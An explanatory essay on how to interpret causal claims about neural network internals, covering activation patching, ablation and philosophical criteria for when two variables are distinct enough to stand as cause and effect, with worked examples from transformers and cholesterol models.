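# Causal claims about the internals of neural networks and the distinctness of causal variables

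## What a causal claim about a network's internals says

A causal claim about a neural network's internals is a claim that something inside the network, such as an attention head, a neuron or a pattern of activity, affects the network's output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often make such claims, such as "this head copies the name to the end of the sentence" or "this feature makes the model refuse." As in ordinary talk about causes, the cause and the effect must be distinct. Neither can be part of the other, and they can't be the same thing described in different levels of detail. This condition is easy to forget when studying a network. It is also hard to check, because many quantities in a network are sums of others, and the same numbers can be described in several ways.

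Most of the claims concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network, from a text to a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the model first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, from a learned table. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that the rest of the network adds to. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

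Each layer adds to the stream twice. The attention heads come first. At a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, transforms the stream vectors at those positions with a learned matrix, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. This is how information about "Colosseum" reaches the position of "in". Then comes the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. It forms many weighted sums of the numbers in the stream and passes each through a non-linear function, and each number that comes out is the activation of one neuron. Every neuron also has a fixed output vector, which its activation scales up or down. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two additions in roughly this form, leaving aside a rescaling step before each:

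x_mid = x + Σ Attn_h  (a sum over the heads h)

x_next = x_mid + Σ n_u w_u  (a sum over the neurons u)

Here x is the stream vector entering the layer, Attn_h is the output of head h, n_u is the activation of neuron u, and w_u is that neuron's output vector.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream vector at the final position by one more learned matrix, which yields a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and a sampling step picks a token, say "Rome". This token is the last effect of the pass. It is added to the end of the prompt, and the next pass begins with "The Colosseum is in Rome" as its input.

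Layers run in order, and attention heads take input only from the current position and earlier ones, so influence within a forward pass runs one way and no activation can affect itself.

### Networks as causal models

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a function that determines the variable's value from the values of other variables. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, illustrate this with a forest fire. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes, M be 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and F be 1 if the forest burns. If either lightning or a match is enough to start the fire, the mechanism for F is F = max(L, M). The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, so setting L and M determines F, but starting the fire some other way doesn't change L or M.

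An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by overriding its mechanism, while leaving the other mechanisms in place. To model someone stopping the arsonist, we replace whatever determines M with the constant 0, keep the rule for F, and recompute F, which shows that the forest still burns if there is lightning.

Halpern and Hitchcock point out that the modeller chooses the variables, and that no set of variables is uniquely correct. Once the modeller has chosen them, which equations among them are true depends on the world. An experiment on a network can therefore show what happens when someone sets a variable without showing that the variable was a sensible one to pick.

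A transformer fits the definition exactly. Its variables are the input tokens, the activations and the logits, and its mechanisms are the formulas above with the trained weights filled in. Anyone with access to the weights can read and overwrite every value. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) contrast neural networks with weather, brains and economies, whose small-scale variables nobody can measure or manipulate as precisely. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) say the only limit is how much computation the researcher's tools require.

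A network's weights and formulas account for every output, so in one sense researchers already know the causal facts. They investigate further because a list of billions of multiplications explains very little to a person. They want variables that are larger or more meaningful than single numbers, but when they group and rename the numbers, they can end up with two variables that are not distinct.

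### Patching and ablation

A network with three nodes is enough to show the two standard experiments. Let X be the input, H = 2X the hidden node, and Y = 3H + X the output. When X = 1, H is 2 and Y is 7. When X = 4, H is 8 and Y is 28.

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces an activation in one run with its value from a run on another input. For example, running the network on X = 4 gives H = 8. If H is then set to 8 during a run on X = 1, the output is 3 × 8 + 1 = 25 instead of 7. Changing the input from 1 to 4 raises Y by 21. Patching H alone raises it by 18, and the other 3 come from the direct route from X to Y. The same procedure works in a language model. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) save the activations from "The Louvre is in", run the model on "The Colosseum is in" with, for example, one MLP layer's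 output overwritten, and measure how the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" change. They then repeat this for the other layers. Both prompts are in English and state where a landmark is, so the patch leaves those features unchanged and identifies the components that handle the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead identify the components that handle the language. Copying an activation from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the behaviour needs the activation, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other.

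Ablation replaces an activation with zero, an average or a value from a random input, to see what depends on it. In the run on X = 1, setting H to zero gives Y = 1, a drop of 6. Setting H to 5, its average over the two runs, gives Y = 16, a rise of 9. The same node in the same run seems to push the output up in the first experiment and hold it down in the second. Both results are correct, but the first shows what would happen if H were 0 and the second what would happen if H were 5. Readers can't tell which was tested if a report contains only the words "we ablated H". Zero can also be a value that the activation never takes in normal use. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying the models that score other models' answers, treats zero ablation as outside the normal range by construction. Many authors use "activation patching" for both kinds of experiment.

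### What the claim names as the cause

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) sorts the field's studies by the internal variable each treats as a cause. For all of them, it defines the indirect effect of a variable z as the difference in some measure m of the output between a normal run of the network and a run with z set to another value. The choice of z varies from study to study, and "z caused the output" means something quite different when z is an attention head than when it is a concept.

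| Cause named in the claim | What the experimenter sets | What the experimenter measures |
|---|---|---|
| Component (head, MLP, layer) | Its whole output vector, at one position or several | Logits, often the gap between two candidate tokens |
| Neuron | One number | Logits, or how often a behaviour appears |
| Direction or feature | The activation's value along one direction, with the rest kept | Logits, or how often a behaviour appears |
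| High-level variable ("these two inputs are equal") | A group of activations that stands for the variable | Whether the output is the one that the high-level model predicts |
| Output token | The token in the text, by swapping or deleting it | Probabilities of later tokens |

The field's most familiar test case for claims about components is a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a competent model completes with "Mary". *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes it as one of four tasks. A researcher overwrites one attention head's output and measures the change in the logit gap between "Mary" and "John". Heads are few enough to test one by one. But a head's output is a vector of many numbers, and most heads seem to have several functions, so a claim that the head caused the change doesn't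 specify which part of its output was responsible.

Claims about neurons are often more exact. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues describe work on image generators in which researchers found neurons tied to trees or windows, then forced them on or off to confirm the effect on the picture. But papers define "neuron" differently. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) uses the word only for the numbers in the middle of an MLP, while the MIB benchmark uses it for any single entry of any hidden vector, including the residual stream. Two papers can therefore both report that "neurons" control a behaviour when the researchers overwrote different parts of the network.

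A direction is a weighted combination of many entries. Suppose an activation has two entries, (3, 1), and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The activation's value along the direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. To raise that value to 5 without changing anything at right angles to the direction, the researcher adds 2.4 times the direction, which changes both entries and gives (4.44, 2.92). The weights 0.6 and 0.8 are not stored in the network, so the researcher has to find them, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of such directions.

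People often call a direction like this a feature. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" can mean either the internal direction or the property of the input that the direction represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. An experimenter can overwrite only the direction in the middle of a run, so a claim that "the bridge feature" caused an answer is about a pattern of numbers, regardless of what the pattern represents.

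High-level variables are further still from the raw numbers. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small network that takes four numbers and computes whether two comparisons agree: whether the first number equals the second, and whether the third equals the fourth. Two hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), which have the same value exactly when x₁ and x₂ are equal. The experimenter can therefore set the high-level variable "the first two are equal" by setting both units. Suppose the first two numbers in an input match and the last two differ, so the comparisons disagree. The experimenter then overwrites the two units with their values from an input whose first two numbers differ. Both comparisons now come out "unequal", so the network's answer should change to "agree". If it did not, "the first two are equal" would be a poor description of what those units do.

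An experimenter can test the influence of output tokens without access to the network's internals. In the simplest version, described by Ferrando and colleagues, the experimenter deletes a token from the text and measures its influence by how much the probability of a later token drops. Deletion can leave a text unlike those the model normally processes, so replacing the token with another plausible one is often a cleaner test.

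### Claims about many inputs and claims about one run

"This head causes the model to name the right person" might mean that the head tends to do so over a range of sentences, or that it did so for this particular sentence. The same distinction applies to the forest fire. The rule F = max(L, M) holds whether or not anything ever burned, but whether lightning caused last night's fire depends on what happened last night.

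*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with refusals. If the activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, that is only a correlation. If setting those activations changes how often the model refuses over a set of prompts, that is a causal effect for those prompts. If someone has tricked the model into complying with one harmful prompt, we can also ask what change to the activations would have made it refuse that prompt.

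An average effect may not reflect the effect on any single prompt. Suppose that ablating a head raises the gap between "Mary" and "John" by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half. The average effect is zero, even though the head makes a difference every time. A large effect on one prompt also doesn't show what the effect will be on another, and Heimersheim and Nanda hold that patching results apply only to the kinds of prompts tested.

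Joshi and colleagues think that most claims about what would have happened in a single case remain unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for the simplest claims, since anyone with the weights and the prompt can run that prompt again with one activation overwritten and observe the result. Their worry has more force when the claim is about a concept such as harmfulness, because the rerun shows the effect of overwriting the activation but does not show whether the activation represented harmfulness or something that usually accompanies it.

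### Dependence that is not causation

All these experiments test for dependence by changing one variable and seeing whether another changes. Halpern and Hitchcock, in a discussion of the philosopher David Lewis, give an example of complete dependence without causation. Martha says "hello" loudly. If she had not said "hello", she could not have said "hello" loudly, so the loud greeting depends on the greeting. But saying "hello" did not cause her to say it loudly, because there was only one utterance and "loudly" just describes it more fully.

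Interventions show the difference. In the three-node network, an experimenter can hold H at 8 and Y at 0 in the same run. No run without intervention would produce that pair of values, but the pair is not contradictory. If instead one variable represents whether Martha says "hello" and another represents whether she says "hello" loudly, nobody can set the first to "no" and the second to "yes", because she cannot say "hello" loudly without saying "hello".

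## Testing whether two variables are distinct

Martha's loud "hello" is one of many cases in which one thing depends on another without being its effect. Quantities inside a network can be related in the same way, and an experiment that only measures dependence won't distinguish this relation from causation. Philosophers first raised the problem as an objection to a theory of causation, and later turned their answers into rules for building causal models.

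### Dependence that comes from logic, parts and definitions

In 1973 Lewis proposed that an event depends causally on a second, distinct event if the first would not have occurred without the second. Jaegwon Kim replied the same year, in *Causes and Counterfactuals*, with four kinds of case in which one event would not have occurred without another but was not caused by it.

Some noncausal dependencies between events come from logic. If yesterday had not been Monday, today would not be Tuesday, and if George had not been born in 1950, he could not have turned 21 in 1971. Others hold between an event and its parts. Kim could not have written "Larry" without writing "r" twice in a row, but writing the two r's is part of writing the name. A dependency can also arise when a person does one thing by doing another. If Kim opens a window by turning a knob, turning the knob causes the window to be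 open, but it doesn't cause his opening of the window. Finally, one event can determine another without causing it. When Kim's sister had her first child, he became an uncle because of what the word "uncle" means.

The mistake in the window case is the easiest to repeat by accident when writing about a network. If copying a name consists partly of attending to it, then saying that attending to "Mary" caused a head to copy "Mary" is like saying that turning the knob caused the opening of the window. "Attending to 'Mary' raised the logit for 'Mary'" avoids the problem, because the higher logit, like the open window, is a further state that could have come about some other way.

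In the second volume of his *Philosophical Papers* (1986), Lewis counts two events as distinct only if they are not the same event, neither is part of the other, and they share no part. He illustrates the last condition by extending Kim's example. Writing "Larr" and writing "rry" overlap in "rr", so the whole of one can't cause the other, although the first part of "Larr" might be a cause of "rry". According to *Causation and Distinct Events*, philosophers generally take "distinct" to mean only "not identical", which is too weak to exclude "Cambridge events". These are changes in what is true of a thing that come entirely from changes elsewhere, as when Kim becomes an uncle.

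Lewis's "hello" case shows why non-identity isn't enough for distinctness. John is tense and says "hello" too loudly, and Fred greets him back. Fred would also have answered a soft "hello", so his reply depends on the greeting but not on its loudness. John's tension is a cause of the loudness but not of the greeting. Lewis concludes that the greeting and the loud greeting are two events, since they have different causes and effects. But the loud greeting could not have occurred without the greeting, so the two are not distinct and neither causes the other.

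In a model that sometimes apologises when it refuses a request, one attention head might affect whether the model refuses, while another affects only whether a refusal comes with an apology. A researcher then has good reason to keep both descriptions, "refused" and "refused with an apology", but it would be a mistake to report that the first caused the second.

### Halpern and Hitchcock's rules for choosing variables

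Halpern and Hitchcock extend Lewis's requirement from events to variables, so that the values of different variables should not stand for logically related events. In Martha's case, let H₁ be 1 if she says "hello" and 0 if she doesn't, and let H₂ be 1 if she says it loudly and 0 if she doesn't. A causal model is supposed to give the result of any intervention on its variables, but setting H₁ to 0 and H₂ to 1 has no meaning, because Martha can't say "hello" loudly without saying it. The other three combinations are all possible.

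This approach avoids the long philosophical debate over whether a push that is also a hard push is one event or two, which Halpern and Hitchcock call a pseudoproblem. They ask instead which variables describe the effects of interventions without misleading anyone. In their example, a homeowner's front door is stuck and opens only if he pushes hard, but any push sets off the alarm. One variable can handle both effects, with values of 0 for no push, 1 for a normal push and 2 for a hard one. The door opens at 2, and the alarm goes off at 1 or 2. The same fix works for Martha, with the values "silent", "quiet" and "loud", and for the apologetic refusal.

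They also give a converse rule that the values of a single variable should exclude each other. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. A modeller might use one variable, H, which is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does. But both rocks could hit, or neither. To see that Suzy's throw mattered, the modeller has to suppose that Billy's rock misses, as it in fact did, and remove Suzy's throw, so that neither rock hits. H has no value for that case, so in this model the shattering never depends on Suzy's throw. Using two variables, one for each rock, solves the problem. A variable for "which of these two heads moved the name" has the same fault, since both heads might move it, or neither.

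Two variables can also be unsuitable for the same model because one presupposes the other. If Jones had not been born, he would not have died, but a coroner would not list his birth as a cause of death. Halpern and Hitchcock explain this with a variable D, which is 1 if Jones dies shortly before his 80th birthday and 0 if he lives on. If he was never born, D is neither 1 nor 0, so a model containing D can't support the claim that his birth caused his death. Adding a third value to D, "never lived", wouldn't help, because that value would be logically tied to the birth variable, and the two variables would have the same problem as H₁ and H₂.

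Presupposition matters when a paper measures both whether a model refuses and whether its answers are correct, because a refusal is neither a correct nor an incorrect answer. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions and gets 70 right. After a researcher ablates a head, the model refuses 20 questions it had answered correctly and 20 it had answered incorrectly, and its other answers stay the same. Its accuracy on the questions it still answers is 50 out of 60, or 83%, up from 70%. The head affected refusals, and accuracy rose only because the refused questions were no longer counted.

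Their last rule concerns time. Suppose a careless camper will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and will start a fire if he goes. If F stands for "there is a fire at some time" and C for "he goes camping", the modeller has to write both C = 1 − F and F = C, which no values satisfy. Using separate variables for a May fire and a June fire removes the contradiction. The same problem can arise when a model generates text, because an activation affects which token the model picks, and that token then affects activations in the next pass. A single variable for "the text mentions Paris" could therefore be both a cause and an effect of a head's activity. Using a separate variable for each pass keeps the order clear.

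### Independent fixability

James Woodward, a philosopher who analyses causation in terms of interventions, combines these requirements into one condition. In Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* it applies to a whole set of variables at once. Let the variables be X₁, …, Xₙ, and let R(Xᵢ) be the set of values that Xᵢ can take individually. The set satisfies independent fixability if:

for every choice of x₁ in R(X₁), …, xₙ in R(Xₙ), it is possible to set X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ together, each by its own intervention.

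A single impossible combination, such as (0, 1) for Martha's two variables, is enough for the set to fail.

Woodward uses "possible" in a wider sense than "causally possible". Logic, mathematics, the meanings of the terms and some structural facts about a system can rule out a combination, but the system's causal laws can't. He admits that the condition relies on a prior understanding of possibility and does not explain it. Someone still has to judge, for example, that a loud "hello" without a "hello" makes no sense. Independent fixability gives them a definite list of settings to judge.

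Checking which combinations of values are possible often gives a better answer than judging how closely two ideas seem connected. In mechanics, any position can go with any momentum, so the two variables pass this test even though momentum is mass times the rate of change of position. People can want beer and not drink it, or drink it out of politeness without wanting it, so all four combinations of wanting and drinking are possible. These variables pass too, although philosophers once argued that the desire to drink beer can't cause drinking it because the two are "logically connected". Woodward says the relation would no longer be causal if someone insisted that drinking without the desire is impossible by definition.

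Distinctness matters when researchers name a feature after its effect. A direction called "the refusal direction" can cause refusals if the researcher identifies it independently of that effect, for instance as a fixed list of numbers, because that list could have had no effect on refusals. If "the refusal direction" just means "whichever direction makes the model refuse", the claim that it makes the model refuse is true by definition.

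Woodward also uses the condition to show that a quantity belonging to a whole can be distinct from a quantity belonging to its part. People often infer that the quantities can't be distinct because the whole and the part aren't. For example, ion channels are part of a nerve cell's membrane, yet the voltage across the membrane affects how well the channels conduct. Experimenters showed this with a voltage clamp, which holds the voltage at a chosen level whatever the channels are doing. Woodward still accepts that a whole can't cause its own part, and he agrees with William Bechtel and Carl Craver that a change in the shape of the protein rhodopsin can't cause the visual signalling process of which it is a stage.

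A language model has similar cases. The sampling temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax, is a setting of the whole model, and an attention head is part of the model. A user can still choose any temperature and overwrite the head's output with any vector. The temperature can also affect the head, because it influences which token the model picks, and that token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass.

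#### Testing pairs and testing sets

Two variables can be related by definition even when every combination of their values seems possible. Paul Horwich, in an essay on Lewis's theory, gives the example that if John had not been killed, his wife would not have been widowed. Take the variables "John is killed" and "the woman he married is widowed". All four combinations seem possible, since she might not be widowed by his killing if they had divorced, and she might be widowed without a killing if he died of an illness. Adding a third variable, "they are still married", shows the connection, because it is a contradiction to say that he is killed while they are still married and she is not widowed.

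The softmax produces the same pattern. In a vocabulary with only two tokens, "Rome" and "Paris", the probability of "Rome" is

p = exp(z_Rome) / (exp(z_Rome) + exp(z_Paris)),

where each z is a logit. If z_Rome is 2 and z_Paris is 0, p is about 0.88. If both logits are 2, p is 0.5. So z_Rome can stay at 2 while p takes different values, and the pair looks independent. Once z_Paris is in the set, it fails, because no one can have both logits at 2 and p at 0.9 if p means the number given by this formula. When a definition connects two variables, the test should therefore include everything else that the definition mentions.

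### Impossible settings and settings that never occur

A combination of values that never appears in the data may still be possible. The small network from the first section, which checks whether two numbers are equal, has two hidden units that compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). No input makes both units positive, since x₁ can't be both larger and smaller than x₂. But a researcher can overwrite both units with 1 and compute the rest of the network. The units are distinct, and they are never positive together on real inputs because of the weights that feed them.

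Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, distinguish patterns that a mechanism produces from patterns that hold by definition. Only in the first case is there a mechanism that another could replace. Their example is the number of hours a person spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else in one day. The four numbers must add up to 24, so no one can set all of them to 7. This also makes it hard to say what an intervention on one of them would be. If someone exercises an hour more and works an hour less, the effect of the extra exercise on their health can't be separated from the effect of working less.

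A model's output probabilities add up to one, so "Rome" and "Paris" can't both have a probability of 0.9. A claim that a change in the probability of "Rome" caused the probability of "Paris" to fall usually reflects this constraint. Logits aren't constrained this way, so a researcher can set each one to any number.

Some cases are hard to classify. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a train that takes either the left or the right track to a station. They say that a variable for "the train is on the left track" and another for "the train is on the right track" are arguably not independent, since a train can't be on both at once. This is less clearly a matter of logic than Martha's greeting. They recommend variables for whether each track is blocked, because either, both or neither might be. A modeller who is unsure whether a combination is impossible can often avoid the question in the same way,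 by choosing different variables.

A network may behave strangely when a researcher forces it into a setting that never occurs on its own, so the result may not apply to normal runs. This does not justify treating the two variables as one.

### Whether variables that fail may share a model

Two variables can fail the test even when both seem useful. Let N be a neuron's activation, and let S be whether the neuron is active, meaning that N is above zero. N and S are not distinct, because N cannot be 6 while S is "inactive". Suppose the output Y is 2 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. It would be natural to say that S affects Y, and to want N in the model as well.

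The philosophers Eronen, Yang and Hoffmann-Kolss have argued that such models are problematic. The usual way to find out whether a variable has a direct effect is to change it while holding every other variable in the model fixed. But no one can change S while N is fixed at 6, so the experiment that would give meaning to an arrow from S to Y is impossible. A modeller who insists on that experiment may conclude that S has no effect on Y and that N alone does.

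Woodward thinks that a modeller can sometimes include both variables. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), he argues that the conclusion rests on a mistake about what to hold fixed. S cannot change while N stays the same, so he allows N to change along with S, which requires revising the definition of an intervention. In his later work on levels, he also requires the effect to be the same, or nearly always the same, however the higher-level value comes about. S meets this condition in the example, since Y is 2 whether N is 0.5 or 6. If Y were equal to N, setting S to "active" would have no definite effect on Y, and S would not count as its cause.

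Woodward seems right that it is unreasonable to require holding N fixed, because S would then fail the test for a reason that has nothing to do with the network. The critics are right that the ordinary rules for reading a causal model no longer apply when the model contains both N and S. Neither position allows an arrow between N and S, so a paper that keeps both variables should not draw one. It should also state how it changed N when it set S.

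### A checklist, with six pairs from a network

Listing every combination of values is feasible for two yes-or-no variables but not for vectors. Five questions help find an impossible combination quickly. It makes sense to ask them in this order because a diagram of the network is often enough to answer the early ones, while the later ones require thinking about what the words mean.

1. Identity: do both names refer to the same quantity at the same point in the run?
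2. Parthood: does one quantity contain the other, or do they share a component? This question is about the numbers, so it isn't enough that a head is part of a layer.
3. Definition: does the definition of one mention the other? If it does, add everything else in the definition to the set and look for an impossible combination there.
4. Implication: does some value of one variable rule out a value of the other because of logic or meaning?
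5. Presupposition: does one variable have no value at all when the other takes certain values?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, neither variable can cause the other as currently defined. If every answer is no, the variables are distinct, and finding out whether one affects the other requires an experiment.

| Pair | Combination to try | What rules it out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
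| Residual stream leaving layer 5; residual stream entering layer 6 | (3, 1) for one and (0, 0) for the other | Identity | One variable with two names |
| A layer's activation vector; its first coordinate | (3, 1) for the vector and 5 for the coordinate | Parthood | Not distinct |
| The logit for "Rome"; the probability computed from it | Both logits at 2 and the probability at 0.9, in the two-token vocabulary | Definition | Not distinct, if "probability" means the result of the formula |
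| "Answers 'Paris'"; "answers with a city" | Yes for "Paris" and no for a city | Implication | Not distinct |
| "Refuses"; "the answer is right or wrong" | A refusal with a right answer | Presupposition | Not distinct |
| The outputs of two heads in one layer | Any two vectors | Nothing | Distinct |

Although the two heads are distinct, neither affects the other within a forward pass. Both take their input from the stream that enters the layer, and neither receives the other's output, so overwriting one during a run would not change the other. If their outputs rise and fall together over many prompts, that is because they share an input.

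It is easy in a write-up to treat naming a city and answering "Paris" as separate steps in a causal chain. Suppose a researcher raises the activation along some direction and the model's answer changes from "bread" to "Paris". The researcher could correctly report both that the intervention made the model answer with a city and that it made the model answer "Paris". But saying that the direction makes the model name a city, and that naming a city makes it answer "Paris", would count one change twice. A single variable with the values "Paris", "another city" and "not a city" records the same results without the false step. The chain would be legitimate if its middle step were an activation that represents cities in general, since a researcher could set that activation and the answer separately.

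### When the verdict depends on the model of the run

Two of the verdicts in the table can depend on how a researcher models the run. The softmax computes probabilities from the logits and stores them in memory, where the sampling step reads them. A researcher could leave both logits at 2 and overwrite the stored probabilities with 0.9 for "Rome" and 0.1 for "Paris". The model would then pick "Rome" nine times out of ten. If the variable is the stored number, the logits are among its causes, and the softmax formula is its mechanism, which an intervention can override. If the variable is defined as whatever the formula gives for the current logits, setting it to any other value is a contradiction.

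Similarly, if a program keeps one copy of the residual stream as layer 5 leaves it and another as layer 6 receives it, a researcher could overwrite the second copy without changing the first. The two would then be separate variables, joined by a mechanism that copies the first to the second. A claim that the first causes the second would be true, though most readers would learn little from it.

Either way of modelling the run is acceptable if the researcher uses it consistently. The mistake is to overwrite a stored number and then draw a conclusion about the quantity that the formula defines. For example, if a researcher overwrites the stored results for both tokens with 0.9, the program may accept the numbers, but they are no longer probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if two probabilities were both that high.

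How a variable is measured can also change whether it is distinct from another. "Answers 'Paris'" implies "answers with a city" in any model of the run, so those two variables are not distinct. But many experiments decide whether an answer names a city by searching for words on a list or by asking a second language model to judge. The variable is then "the answer is marked as a city", and either method can make mistakes. A judge might mark "Paris" as a person's name or "bread" as a city. Any answer can occur with or without the mark, so the answer and the mark are distinct, and the answer is a cause of the mark. A paper that calls this mark "answers with a city" gives two variables the same name, and readers have to check the method to find out which one its claims are about.

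## Wholes and parts in layers, heads and the residual stream

Researchers can describe what an attention layer does as a whole or what each of its heads does, and both descriptions can be right. But including both a layer and its heads in a single list of causes is a problem, because the layer's output is the sum of the heads' outputs.

### One effect at two grains

Suppose an attention layer has two heads, A and B, which add 6 and 2 to the logit for "Mary", and no later component responds to their outputs. Setting A's output to zero lowers the logit by 6, setting B's to zero lowers it by 2, and setting the whole layer's to zero lowers it by 8. If a table lists the layer, head A and head B as three causes, each measurement is correct, but they add up to 16, twice what the layer contributes.

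Ablating the layer is the same intervention as ablating both heads, so the experiment on the layer doesn't reveal a third cause. A paper can report that the layer adds 8, or that A adds 6 and B adds 2. It can also treat one layer as a unit and list another layer's heads separately, as long as it counts no head twice. To single out A and still account for the whole layer, it should list A and "the rest of the layer", which adds 2.

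The effects of the heads don't always add up to the effect of the layer. Suppose heads A and B contribute 6 and 2 to the logit, but a later component caps their combined contribution at 7. Ablating the layer lowers the logit by 7. Ablating A leaves 2, a drop of 5, and ablating B leaves 6, a drop of 1, so the separate drops add up to only 6. This is because the heads supply 1 more than the cap lets through, and ablating either head removes that surplus before the logit starts to fall. The two separate experiments therefore subtract the surplus twice, while the experiment on the layer subtracts it once. The missing 1 comes from this difference and not from anything the layer does beyond what its heads do.

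### The residual stream as an effect and as a sum

The residual stream after an attention layer is the stream that entered the layer plus the outputs of the heads. Suppose the incoming stream has a value of 1 along the direction that raises the logit for "Mary". Heads A and B add 6 and 2, so the outgoing stream has a value of 9. As with the softmax probabilities, A's output is a cause of this 9 if "the stream" means a stored number, and a part of it if "the stream" means a number defined as the sum.

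If "the residual stream" means the result that the program stores for later layers to read, then addition is the mechanism that produces it, and A's output is one of its causes. A researcher can leave A's output at 6 and overwrite the stored result with 4. If the stream is instead defined as the sum, it can't be 4 while the terms are 1, 6 and 2, because they add up to 9.

Most patching experiments on the stream overwrite the stored result, so it usually makes sense to treat the stream as an effect of the heads. But a paper that credits head A with 6 and the stream with 9 still can't add the two numbers. Later layers read only the stream, so A affects the logit only through it, and the stream's 9 already includes A's 6.

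Some programs never compute the heads' outputs separately, so a researcher cannot overwrite them. A common implementation joins the heads' intermediate results into one long vector and multiplies it by a single matrix to get the layer's output. A researcher can calculate head A's contribution afterwards, but changing that value doesn't affect the run unless someone rewrites the program to add the heads' outputs one at a time.

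No program can change an activation vector and its coordinates independently, because there is no operation that turns 3 and 1 into the vector (3, 1) for a researcher to override. Changing a stored copy of the first coordinate to 5 would only make the copy inaccurate.

### Causal models with constraints

An ordinary causal model has to give a result for every combination of interventions, so it can't contain both a total and its parts if the total is their sum by definition. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) extends causal models to allow such combinations of variables. Its main example is cholesterol. Doctors commonly report total cholesterol, but LDL contributes to plaque in the arteries and HDL helps to clear it. If these were the only two kinds, nobody could set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, because 120 and 70 make 190.

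A causal model with constraints has three elements:

1. The signature, S, lists the variables and the values each can take. It separates exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, from endogenous ones, which the model is about.
2. The equations, F, are the mechanisms. In a standard model every endogenous variable has one, but here some may have none.
3. The constraints, C, are the set of all complete assignments of values that the definitions allow.

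The fuller version of the example includes a third kind of cholesterol, VLDL. Diet affects HDL, LDL and VLDL, and VLDL raises triglycerides, another fat in the blood. Plaque increases with LDL and triglycerides and decreases with HDL. The constraint TOT = HDL + LDL + VLDL determines total cholesterol, which has no equation of its own.

To find the result of an intervention, the modeller overrides the variable's equation as usual, then looks for assignments in C that satisfy all the equations. A patient with an HDL of 50, an LDL of 120 and a VLDL of 30 has a total of 200. If someone sets LDL to 100, the total falls to 180 and plaque decreases. But if they set the total to 220, there is no solution, because the patient's diet still fixes the three parts at values that add up to 200.

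In this formalism, a claim about what would happen under an intervention is true if it holds in every solution, so if the intervention has no solution, "plaque would increase" and "plaque would decrease" are both true. A modeller therefore has to check that a solution exists before inferring an effect.

Beckers and colleagues add an operation called disconnection, written disc(X), which removes the equation for X so that only the constraints restrict its value. The modeller can then set the total to 220 and say which parts are free to change:

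| Parts disconnected | Resulting values | Effect on plaque |
|---|---|---|
| LDL | HDL 50, LDL 140, VLDL 30 | Increases |
| HDL | HDL 70, LDL 120, VLDL 30 | Decreases |
| VLDL | HDL 50, LDL 120, VLDL 50 | Increases, through triglycerides |
| All three | Any values that add up to 220 | Depends on the values |

When all three parts are disconnected, a claim about plaque holds only if it is true for every combination that adds up to 220.

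For the attention layer, let L be the layer's contribution, with the constraint L = A + B and no equation of its own. Setting A and B to zero makes L zero. Setting L to zero while A stays at 6 and B at 2 leaves no solution. Setting L to zero with only A disconnected gives A = −2 and B = 2, which nobody would call ablating the layer. The formalism also makes precise Woodward's proposal that a neuron's activation may change when someone sets the neuron to "active", which amounts to disconnecting the activation. The modeller still has to decide whether a relation is a mechanism or a constraint. For example, the stored residual stream needs an equation in F, while the stream defined as a sum needs a constraint in C.

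Another example from Beckers and colleagues applies directly to activation vectors. They describe a point both by its two coordinates and by its distance and angle from the origin. Suppose the point is (3, 4), which is 5 from the origin, and someone sets the first coordinate to 4. The point moves to (4, 4) if the second coordinate stays the same, to about (4, 5.33) if the angle stays the same, and to (4, 3) if the distance stays the same. Researchers who edit an activation face the same choice of whether to keep the other coordinates, the vector's direction or its length fixed. Later layers may respond differently to each edit, so researchers should report what they kept fixed.

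### Ambiguous interventions

The cholesterol example comes from *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Spirtes and Scheines call an intervention ambiguous when the value it sets leaves the underlying causes undetermined. In their version, HDL and LDL are each either low or high, and total cholesterol is "medium" when exactly one of them is high. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 if only HDL is high and 0.8 if only LDL is high. Their figures imply a rate of about 0.48 across the whole population, so setting someone's total to "medium" could greatly lower their risk or greatly raise it.

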